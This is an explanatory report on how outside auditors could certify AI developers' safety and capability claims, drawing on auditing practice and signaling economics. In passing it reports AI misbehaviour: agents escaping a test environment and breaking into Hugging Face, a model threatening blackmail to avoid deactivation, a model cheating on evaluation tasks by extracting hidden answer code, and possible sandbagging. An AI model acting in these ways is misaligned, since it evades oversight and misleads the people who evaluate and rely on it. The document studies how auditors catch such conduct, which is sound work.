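# Certifying AI developers' safety evaluations and capability claims

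## Who certifies what about an AI developer, and on what evidence

Companies that build large AI models publish claims about what those models can do and how safe they are, but keep most of the evidence to themselves. In certification, an outside party examines the evidence and publishes a conclusion that people who will never see the evidence can act on. Financial auditors, food inspectors and product-testing laboratories have long worked this way, but the practice is new for AI. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) judged in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Pressure to change that has grown since. On 29 September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document that includes a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor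 or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

### The parties and the terms

Certification involves four parties. The developer trains the model and makes the claim. The auditor, who must be independent of the developer, examines the claim. The relying party acts on the auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence. It may be a bank choosing a model for its call centre, an insurer setting a premium, an investor, a regulator or an ordinary user. The overseer decides who is fit to audit and can withdraw that approval.

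The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation, oversees the auditing of American public companies' accounts. It sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and disciplines them. For AI, such an overseer exists mostly as a proposal. Brundage and colleagues proposed a similar "auditor of auditors" in January 2026. In the meantime, evaluators can use AEF-1, a voluntary checklist, to show that they worked under a baseline of independence, access and transparency. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), the checklist does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system. The same paper describes a stronger proposal, by Hadfield and Clark, under which governments would license private verifiers and require developers to submit to them.

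Evaluation, verification and audit mean different things. Evaluation is any activity that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do, or how an organisation runs it. Verification is confirming whether one specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination by a qualified outside party that combines evaluation and verification and ends in a stated conclusion. A laboratory that runs hacking tests on a model and reports the score has carried out an evaluation. If it checks whether the developer's published score is correct, it is doing verification. An auditor would also ask whether those were the right tests and whether the developer ran others it did not disclose, then state a conclusion and indicate how much error or deception the checking could rule out.

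A certificate is an outside party's published statement that a defined claim or standard is met, within a stated scope and period. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines accreditation as formal recognition that a certification body operates according to international standards. The auditor certifies the developer, and the overseer accredits the auditor. Although people often speak of "ISO certification", ISO writes standards and does not certify or accredit anyone. Separate bodies issue the certificates, some of them without accreditation. A relying party therefore needs to check who issued a certificate and who, if anyone, accredited the issuer.

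### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a developer says that its deployed model completes fewer than 5% of a defined set of network-intrusion exercises. In each exercise, which specialists call "capture the flag", the model gets some tools and has to break into a practice computer network and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. The developer is only reporting a score, but most readers will take it to mean that the model cannot break into networks.

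That larger statement is an ability claim, that the model *cannot* do X, and a score alone does not establish it. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early treatment of how a developer might argue that a system is safe, sets out the other steps. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists the strategies by which the model could cause the harm. It then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. The developer trains the model to do these tasks, and the model still fails. The developer also needs good reason to think that such training brings out whatever ability the model has. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) applies the same structure to cyber attacks, and asks the developer to explain why success at the exercises is a strong indicator of real-world skill. The 5% figure supplies only one part of this argument, and the developer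 still has to provide the rest.

A tendency claim is that the model does not *tend* to do X, even if it can. For example, a developer might claim that its model, working unsupervised on a company's servers, does not try to switch off the software that monitors it. A model capable of doing so could still satisfy this claim for years. The evidence has to come from watching what the model does when it has the opportunity, because a score on assigned exercises is weak evidence of that.

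A safeguard claim is a claim that protective measures stop *users* from doing X. For example, the public version of the model refuses a customer's request to break into a competitor's network, however the customer words it. Such claims usually appear where an ability claim has failed. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, describes the sequence in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). Developers test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, and if it has, they add mitigations and test those. The natural way to test a safeguard is to have people try to get round it.

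A process claim concerns the company rather than the model. For example, the developer might say that it ran the intrusion exercises on the final version before release, as its published safety policy requires. The law has moved furthest on process claims. Illinois' SB 315, quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), requires large developers to retain a third party every year for an independent audit. NPR's September 2026 report that no law required third-party evaluations or fixed how extensive they should be is therefore too sweeping if applied to audits in general. But the Illinois audit covers compliance with the statute's own requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, so a developer could pass it even if its model breaks into networks easily.

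The same number can support different claims, which causes much confusion. The 5% in the example was measured on the deployed model, which has safeguards. If the model declined most of the exercises because they looked like crime, the developer has learned that the refusals work but almost nothing about what the model can do. This is why Brundage and colleagues' list of access types includes versions of the model with minimal safeguards.

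### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all the evidence an auditor can use comes from seven sources. They differ in who produces them and in what a relying party cannot see.

| Evidence | Who produces it | What a relying party cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | The developer's staff | Tests that staff ran and did not report; the exact prompts, tools and number of attempts |
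| Outside tests | An outside laboratory, usually on a version that the developer supplies | Whether that version matches the one on sale; what the testers had no time to try |
| Public benchmarks | Outside researchers write the questions; often the developer runs them | Whether the model met the questions or answers during training |
| Training records | The developer's engineers and their software | Almost all of it: data, computing logs, intermediate versions of the model |
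| Monitoring logs | The developer's automated systems | Events that the monitors missed; alerts that staff dismissed |
| Staff interviews | Employees, answering the auditor | The conversations themselves; who was not available to talk |
| Written statements | The developer's management, over a signature | The facts behind the signature |

Kumari reported in November 2026, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that AI companies still do much of the testing themselves, using automated question sets and specialists who try to provoke bad behaviour. The public sees the results in a system card, the report that accompanies a new model. NPR noted that details of how the testers reached those results can be scant.

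Outside laboratories can re-run the developer's tests or apply their own methods. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that re-running tests may require a near-identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including prompts and scoring rules, and that both are often difficult to get. Time is also short. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but received four, according to SecureBio's disclosure, which NPR cites. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more. The description "independently tested" would not have told readers how long SecureBio had.

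Training records include the data a model learned from, the computing power each training run used, and checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. Certifiers of human skills do without comparable records. ISO's page on *conformity assessment* lists persons alongside products and systems as things that can be assessed, but a driving examiner does not need to know who taught the candidate. The candidate performs the skill in front of the examiner, and someone who drives well for forty minutes can very probably drive the next day too. If a final exam were good enough to certify an AI model in the same way, the developer would not have to open some of its most closely guarded records.

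Monitoring logs record what a model did in use, but only what the monitor was able to catch. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A log that shows no problems is therefore weak support for a tendency claim if the monitor hasn't been tested.

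An auditor can learn from interviews what to ask for, which no document can show. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said of employees, "They help you find your blind spots." A written statement from management adds no new observation, but because management words and signs it, someone can be held responsible if it proves false. What employees say in an interview may need to be put in such a statement before it can be made public. Under terms from November 2026 that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the evaluator Apollo Research may publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo can establish it independently.

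### Three kinds of opacity

Outsiders who call an AI company opaque may be referring to any of three problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The most obvious gap is evidence that the company withholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions settled in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Companies have good reason to withhold some evidence, because a full account of how a model might help with a biological weapon would itself help someone build one. An auditor can solve this problem for the relying party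 by reviewing the material under a confidentiality agreement, if the contract grants access.

An auditor can also receive evidence that it has no way to check. If the developer in the example hands over transcripts of two hundred intrusion exercises, nearly all of them failures, the auditor can read every line and still be unable to tell whether the deployed model or a weaker one produced them. Goyal and colleagues built a small version of this problem. They trained 1,500 simple classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, and had a simulated developer sometimes report a classifier's answer to a different input in place of its real answer. An auditing program then had to tell the honest reports from the swapped ones. The researchers varied how many queries the auditing program could make, how large it was, and how much of the classifier's internal calculations it could see. Access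 to those calculations was decisive, and the layers nearest the input helped most. This result comes from toy models, so it doesn't measure how much access an auditor of a commercial system would need, but it does show that more outputs can be a poor substitute for seeing where they came from. For another task, estimating how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, more queries and computing power helped more than access did.

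The last problem is that evidence can be fully available but hard to interpret, sometimes because there is so much of it. The investigators at OpenAI had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and more access would have given them even more to analyse. In their report, they described the agents' judgement as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones recounted in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

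*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme, that is, to pursue hidden aims against its developers. The reviewers wrote counter-arguments to the developer's reasoning and made them as forceful as possible. One was that the tests recorded behaviour on particular tasks while the claim concerned the absence of an ability, and that nobody had ruled out the model underperforming on purpose. That gap is real, and it also applies to the intrusion exercises. An auditor with access to every log could watch the deployed model fail 96 of 100 exercises and still have to work out whether it lacked the skill, refused to use it or deliberately underperformed, or whether the exercises were puzzles unlike real break-ins.

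## How much a certificate should change a reader's mind

A relying party has to decide how much a certificate, or the lack of one, should change its mind. The developer claims that its deployed model completes fewer than 5% of the intrusion exercises. Suppose a bank thinks this claim is 80% likely to be true, and then learns that an auditor has passed it. How much more confident the bank should become depends on how often the auditor passes true claims and how often it passes false ones.

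### The arithmetic of a pass

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

P(true | pass) = P(pass | true) × P(true) ÷ [P(pass | true) × P(true) + P(pass | false) × P(false)]

Out of 1,000 claims like this one, 800 are true and 200 are false. An auditor who passes 95% of true claims passes 760 of them. If the auditor is lenient and also passes 40% of false claims, 80 false claims pass too. Of the 840 claims that pass, 760 are true, so the bank's belief in a claim that passes should rise from 80% to about 90%. If a strict auditor passes the same share of true claims but only 10% of false ones, 20 false claims pass, and the bank's belief should rise to about 97%.

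Nearly all of the difference comes from how the auditors handle false claims. Even if the lenient auditor never failed an honest developer, a claim that passed would still have only about a 91% chance of being true. An auditor's record with false claims is therefore more useful to know than its record with true ones, but it is also harder to learn, because a false claim that passes may stay undiscovered for years.

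Now suppose the developer hires three lenient auditors, who judge independently, and publishes a pass if it gets one. A true claim will almost certainly get at least one pass, but a false claim will too with probability 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. A published pass should therefore raise a reader's confidence in the claim only to about 84%, barely above where it started.

| What the bank sees | What it should believe |
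|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% |
| A pass from one lenient auditor, the only one hired | 90% |
| A pass from one strict auditor, the only one hired | 97% |
| A pass from at least one of three lenient auditors, failures hidden | 84% |
| A pass from at least one of three strict auditors, failures hidden | 94% |
| Passes from all three lenient auditors, every result shown | 98% |

With the same three lenient auditors, the bank should be 84% confident in the claim if the developer may hide failures and 98% confident if it may not. Auditors who run the same tests on the same transcripts will tend to make the same mistakes, so each extra attempt adds less to a false claim's chance of passing, but three passes are also weaker evidence that a claim is true. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Public notice of each engagement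 before the work starts would help a lot, since the bank could then count the attempts.

### Costs that differ for good and bad

The calculation so far leaves out that developers choose whether to apply, and that choice can be informative. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer could learn from a candidate's education even if it taught nothing useful. His example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive group y in money and effort, and the more productive group only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached some level y* and 1 to everyone else.

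The less productive workers stay out if 2 − y* < 1. The more productive ones invest if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < y* < 2

and the employer can then tell the groups apart perfectly. Being taken for the better worker raises pay by 1, so the condition in general terms is:

cost to the good < gain from being believed < cost to the bad

A multimillion-dollar audit fee does not separate safe developers from unsafe ones if both pay the same, and it may only keep out small honest ones. A difference in cost is not enough either. In Spence's example, education comes only in blocks of one unit or three. One unit would not keep out the less productive workers, and three would cost the more productive workers more than they gained.

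His model also allows a credential that everyone holds and that tells the employer nothing. Suppose half the workers belong to each group and the required level costs the less productive workers less than 0.5. If the employer pays the average, 1.5, to anyone who has the credential and 1 to anyone who lacks it, every worker gets it, because going without it would lower their pay by more than it saved them. An audit label could become equally uninformative if large customers refused to buy without one and every developer could get it easily.

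An audit deters developers with false claims more than those with true ones mainly because they are more likely to fail, and failing hurts only if people hear about it. Suppose a pass is worth 1 to the developer, a published failure does damage L, and the fee is ignored. A developer that knows its claim is false expects 0.4 − 0.6L from the lenient auditor, so it stays away once L exceeds about 0.67. With the strict auditor, that threshold falls to about 0.11. A developer with a true claim expects 0.95 − 0.05L and keeps applying until L reaches 19. If failures stay secret, L is zero and everyone applies. The threat of a published failure doesn't deter a developer that sincerely believes a false claim, which is probably a common case in a young field, so only the auditor's own checking can catch those claims.

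### What silence means

A firm that shows no good evidence presumably has none, because showing it would help the firm. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, formalised this argument using a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know only that a box holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. A seller with three apples would gain by announcing "at least three", so buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty. They likewise take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". The seller therefore reveals the exact number, even when it is low. Paul Milgrom published a version of the argument in the same year, and economists call the process unravelling.

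It depends on several premises, and most of them hold badly for AI developers.

Grossman's argument requires that proof cost nothing, as when a seller proves the weight of a diamond. He set aside the case of a doctor whose contribution to ulcer research would take years of medical training to understand. A developer trying to prove that its model cannot break into networks is much more like the doctor. It may have good evidence and still decide that preparing it for outsiders isn't worth the staff time.

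The seller must also be unable to lie, which Grossman justifies by assuming that buyers can check the statement afterwards and return the goods. Buyers can check the number of apples by counting them, but a bank cannot recount the intrusion exercises.

The unravelling argument, which Asseyer and Weksler (2024) credit to Grossman, Milgrom and two earlier papers, also assumes that buyers know the seller is informed. They can see the size of the box, and they know that the seller has counted. Readers of a system card usually don't know which tests the developer ran, so they cannot notice that one is missing. Brundage and colleagues say that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. The developer may also never have run the test. In Asseyer and Weksler's *Certification Design with Common Values*, a profit-maximising certifier creates this kind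 of confusion itself. Some sellers obtain evidence and others remain uninformed, so buyers cannot tell whether an uncertified seller is uninformed or hiding a bad result. The paper also finds that a less precise test can give the market more information. For AI, that is a reason to prefer a decent audit that most developers take over an excellent one that only two take.

Finally, the seller must have no legitimate reason to keep quiet. AI developers have trade secrets to protect, and some of their findings would help an attacker. Kurlat and Scheuer (2019) give another reason in *Signaling to Experts*. When some buyers can judge quality directly, though imperfectly, some good sellers skip the signal and deal with those buyers. A developer whose main customer runs its own security tests could go without a certificate for that reason.

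Silence is therefore evidence against a claim, but weaker evidence than in the apple market. Suppose, using invented rates, that 30% of developers with true claims stay silent for any of these reasons, and that 90% of those with false claims do. The bank's confidence that the claim is true should then fall from 80% to about 57%, whereas in Grossman's market it would fall to zero.

Two changes would make a developer's omissions more informative. A standard list of what every developer should report, including the number of exercises, the version tested and the attempts allowed, would show readers how much there is to report, so they would notice a blank entry. Giving auditors confidential access would largely remove secrecy as an excuse for leaving things out.

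### What a certifier chooses to reveal

The auditor has interests too. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) found that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the surplus.

Suppose, for example, that the quality of goods is spread evenly from 0 to 100, buyers pay whatever quality they expect, and the certifier charges every seller the same fee. If the certifier publishes exact quality, its most profitable fee is 25. Sellers with quality above 50 pay it, the others sell uncertified at their average quality of 25, and the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller in the market. Now suppose that it certifies anyone who pays, and that buyers assume the worst of anyone uncertified. A certified good sells for the average quality, 50, and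 an uncertified one for nothing, so every seller will pay a fee of almost 50. The certifier earns almost four times as much, but buyers learn nothing about quality, because sellers are paying only to avoid the suspicion that falls on those without a certificate.

The flat fee matters in this example. After the financial crisis of 2007–09, American reformers proposed flat, upfront fees for credit rating agencies because fees that rose with the rating seemed to invite inflated ratings. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, prove that a profit-maximising certifier can earn the same under either kind of fee. It can earn that profit while revealing everything if it may charge more for a better certificate, but under a flat fee it has to pool good sellers with bad ones under the same certificate. A rule that AI auditors charge flat fees should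 therefore come with a rule about what they must publish.

*Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) notes that Lizzeri's result holds in a static setting, where quality is fixed before the certifier arrives. When producers choose how much quality to supply, the certifier has to reveal something, or the producers have no reason to supply it. AI developers choose how much to spend on safety, so an AI certifier would have more reason to reveal something than the one in the example.

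A coarse certificate can also be useful if the standard is high. *Coarse Grades* reports that pass/fail certifiers such as Underwriters Laboratory, an American product-testing company, typically keep exact results confidential. It also contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star only shows that a product meets a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide gives exact energy use. In the intrusion claim, "completes fewer than 5%" covers both a model that completes none of the exercises and one that completes 4.9% of them, and an insurer would probably want to know which of these it is insuring.

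Competition should help, and Lizzeri found that it can lead to full revelation. To study how, Camboni, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling Design*, add schools to Spence's job market that set a fee and decide how closely to monitor their students' effort. With Spence's numbers and equal groups of more and less productive workers, a monopoly school would charge everyone 1.5, the average worth of a worker, and issue the same diploma whatever the student did. No effort is wasted, and the school keeps the entire surplus. Rival schools monitor more closely to attract the more productive students, who want to show that they are different. When competition is strong enough, fees fall to zero, but students put effort into signaling. In the outcome that Camboni and colleagues consider the most robust, each productive student puts in effort equivalent to 0.5 to prove their productivity, an average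 of 0.25 per person across the population.

Their result can flip when fees are capped and some workers do harm on the job. A monopoly school that can't raise its price makes up the money by enrolling more people, including some harmful ones. Competition may then be better for society despite the wasted effort. A government that appointed a single AI auditor and capped its fees would have to watch for the auditor making up revenue in the same way.

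Schools in this model see only effort, whereas an auditor can examine quality directly. The comparison between them fits process claims best, because there the auditor does check what the company did. Even then, the effort isn't necessarily wasted, since a developer may improve its test records to satisfy an auditor.

Competition makes certificates more informative in *Signaling Design*, while a choice of auditors makes them nearly worthless in the shopping calculation, because readers can see more in the first case. In *Signaling Design* each school commits publicly to its policy, and employers see which school a candidate attended, so they discount a diploma from a lax one. In the shopping example the bank cannot see the failed attempts. If it also couldn't tell a strict auditor from a lenient one, clients would have little reason to choose the strict one. Competition among AI auditors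 will raise standards only if readers can compare the auditors' methods and count the attempts.

### A seal that attracted the worse applicants

The theory predicts that a certificate that is easy to get will attract firms that need the reassurance most. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on websites. At the time, sites could buy a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, which relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. Edelman compared the seals with ratings from the company SiteAdvisor across about half a million of the most visited sites. SiteAdvisor's software signed up for email at each site, counted the junk that followed, and installed downloads on test machines to look for spyware.

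By SiteAdvisor's measure, 50 of the 924 sites with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of the 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). Edelman uses Bayes' rule to derive the condition for an informative seal, which is that trustworthy sites must receive it more often than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal did not meet this condition, since about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had it, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy sites. A rational visitor who saw the seal should therefore have become slightly more worried. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

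The share of TRUSTe-certified sites that were untrustworthy grew over time, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (Edelman had no old ratings, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor rated them.) He suggests that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation, and that worse sites then joined to profit from it because users were slow to change their opinion of the seal. TRUSTe seldom revoked a certification, and one of its own fact sheets listed two revocations in ten years.

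A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, evaluated its applicants in detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because with three bad sites the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBBOnLine's were estimated to be untrustworthy more often than uncertified ones. BBBOnLine also struggled with a backlog and later closed the programme to new applicants.

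The study has problems. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, though it conceded that its own programme would err the other way. TRUSTe's privacy rules also put no limit on how much email a site could send, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's test. That is a fair defence of TRUSTe, but it does little for users who took the seal as a general sign of good behaviour, and readers of an AI safety seal could easily make the same mistake.

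AI developers are far fewer than websites, and outsiders watch the largest ones closely, so a bad developer could not go unnoticed the way a bad website could among 924. The lesson about self-reported evidence applies better to AI developers. If a certificate mostly repeats what the applicant wrote on a form, it may most benefit the firms with the most to hide.

### Which acts by AI developers are costly signals

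Under Spence's inequality, something a developer does to win trust is good evidence for a claim only if it would cost much more if the claim were false. Publishing a safety policy mostly fails this test, because the document costs about the same to write either way. Signing a voluntary pledge, such as the one in the White House document of September 2026, mostly fails too. The pledge could become informative later, when outsiders can see who has hired an auditor and on what terms.

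Giving up a veto over publication is a much better signal. A developer whose model really completes fewer than 5% of the exercises loses little by letting the auditor publish whatever it finds, while one making a false claim risks a damaging report, which is the L in the earlier calculation. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. But a developer that keeps control of the scope can give up the veto with little risk, because it can keep the auditor from examining the weak spot.

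Bounties are payments to outsiders who show that a claim is wrong, for instance by getting the model to complete an exercise it supposedly cannot. The developer pays more when outsiders find more faults. At $50,000 each, two successful demonstrations cost $100,000 and forty cost $2 million. Even $2 million is trivial if being believed is worth a billion-dollar contract, so a bounty must be large relative to the developer's gain to separate good claims from bad ones. A cap on total payments weakens the bounty, as does a clause that lets the developer decide what counts as a successful demonstration. The developer can also fix whatever the outsiders find, which is good for safety but lowers the net cost of a false claim.

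Accepting liability comes closest to the theory. Grossman's second case concerns quality that nobody can verify cheaply, such as how well a car is built. But the buyer can see whether the car breaks down, and a warranty against breakdowns costs a maker of bad cars more than a maker of good ones. A developer could likewise promise to compensate a customer if its model breaks into a network without permission. This works for harms that people can observe and trace to the model. It works poorly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Beyond that point, the promise costs a reckless developer no more than a careful one. Insurance could make the promise work for larger harms if the insurer charged riskier developers more.

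The same test applies to whoever issues the certificate. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications. Edelman suggested that issuers who fall short of reasonable care should face liability for their worst mistakes, because they earned a fee only if they certified a site, even wrongly. An AI auditor gives relying parties a reason to think it looked carefully if it accepts some liability to them, but not if it disclaims all reliance.

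A sceptic can object that firms join audits for reasons unrelated to safety. According to Edelman, the companies that founded TRUSTe preferred private certification to the privacy regulation that the Federal Trade Commission was threatening. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audits into public procurement and clarifying insurance cover for AI risks, partly to get more developers to take part. A developer might join to win a defence contract or to head off a bill in Congress.

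A signal can be informative whatever the sender's motive. Spence's workers may study because they enjoy it, and education still separates the more productive from the less productive as long as the less productive would lose more than they gain by getting it. But a procurement rule raises the gain from holding a certificate for every developer, safe or not. Once that gain exceeds what a developer with a false claim would lose by being audited, those developers apply too, and readers can no longer learn anything from the decision to apply. The same is true under a legal requirement, because every developer has to apply.

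The auditor's findings are still informative despite this objection. If every developer must submit to an audit, the bank learns nothing from the fact that this one did, so it has only its original 80% estimate and the auditor's two pass rates to go on. A pass from the strict auditor still raises that estimate to 97%. When contracts or the law bring more developers into audits, unsafe developers can no longer avoid them, so it becomes more important that the auditor can catch a false claim.

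## Stating a safety or capability claim so that it can be checked

An auditor can catch a false claim only if the auditor and the developer agree beforehand what would make it false. Developers rarely specify this in their public statements. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

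That is an encouraging result, but a reader cannot tell from the sentence whether Astra also ran without production safeguards, or what the testers counted as going beyond the target. The number of cases is missing too, so 0% could mean none in ten or none in ten thousand.

### From a sentence to a claim

The developer and the auditor can make a claim like this checkable by agreeing in writing on eight points before anyone runs a test. The table lists these points for the intrusion claim, with invented details.

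| Point to settle | The intrusion claim, written out |
|---|---|
| System and version | The model sold through the public interface on 1 December, identified by its version number |
| Safeguards | All on, as customers get them; a separate claim covers the model with refusals removed |
| Harness | A command line, standard hacking tools, notes kept between steps, six hours per attempt |
| Tasks | 181 different exercises, drawn at random from a private list of 1,000, one attempt at each |
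| Scoring | Finding the hidden text counts as a success, however the model got it |
| Threshold | A true success rate below 5% per attempt, at 95% confidence |
| Elicitation | Two specialists spend three weeks improving the prompts and tools on other exercises first |
| What counts as failure | Five or more successes |

A claim has to specify the model version and safeguards that were tested, because developers may change both shortly before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, took six hours of expert work to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own testers had confirmed the final configuration, but the institute could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). It would be true to say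 that a government institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, but customers would learn little from that about the safeguards on the product they were using.

The tasks in a test determine what its score means. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises advice from Anthropic, which gives the example of a model that refuses every question about suicide. The model would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail to help a user in crisis. Anthropic also warns that small design choices, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, can change the results.

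Tendency claims are harder to state precisely, because someone first has to define a word like "scheming" as something countable. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research jointly counted "covert actions", defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. This definition makes the claim checkable but also narrower, since a model that openly defied its developers would commit no covert action.

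A count of bad behaviour also needs a baseline. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts that in July 2025 the AI Security Institute criticised many scheming tests for having no hypotheses or control conditions. Anthropic had shown that models would threaten to reveal a fictional user's affair to stop him from deactivating them, but its researchers had repeatedly tried to elicit blackmail. Researchers who run such tests reasonably reply that the tests show what a model will do in specific circumstances. To support a claim about what the model tends to do, they would also have to report how often it makes threats when the test emails don't mention deactivation.

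### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra on it with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

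The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. Raising the effort to "low" in the Standard harness halved the score to 17.5%.

News coverage then compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had also printed the comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had already shown how much the harness could raise Sol's score, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

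ARC Prize defends both harnesses because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, with labels. For a claim that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, the higher score matters, because an attacker will use whatever harness works best.

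### One set of results, three scores

A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

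METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. Excluding the cheating attempts gives 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

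The choice of tasks made this worse. The Decoder notes that METR designed only five of its 228 tasks to take 16 hours or more, so the suite provided little evidence about a horizon of 71 hours, let alone 270.

The right scoring rule depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether Sol can be trusted with a long programming job should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about break-ins should probably count it as success, because getting an answer out of a system built to hide it is close to the skill a break-in requires. Under the intrusion claim, obtaining the hidden text therefore counts as success however the model does it. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions affect how often a model cheats, so the claim should record those too.

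### How many attempts are enough

Suppose the model completes none of the exercises. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditor needs enough attempts that a model succeeding 5% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of failing them all:

0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1%  0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

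Showing with 95% confidence that a model's success rate is below 5% takes 59 independent attempts without a success. If OpenAI's 0% for Astra came from 20 independent cases, the true rate could be as high as 14% at the same confidence level. If it came from 300, the limit would be about 1%.

A rule that allows no successes can fail honest developers, because a model with a true success rate of 1% will probably succeed at least once in enough attempts. Allowing a few successes and running more attempts fixes this.

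| Successes allowed | Attempts needed to rule out 5% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 181 | 96% |

With 181 attempts, the auditor passes 96% of models whose true rate is 1% and only 5% of models whose true rate is at the threshold. But a model that succeeds at 4 of 100 exercises could have a true rate of nearly 9%, so a developer could report its score honestly and still be wrong to claim that its true rate is under 5%.

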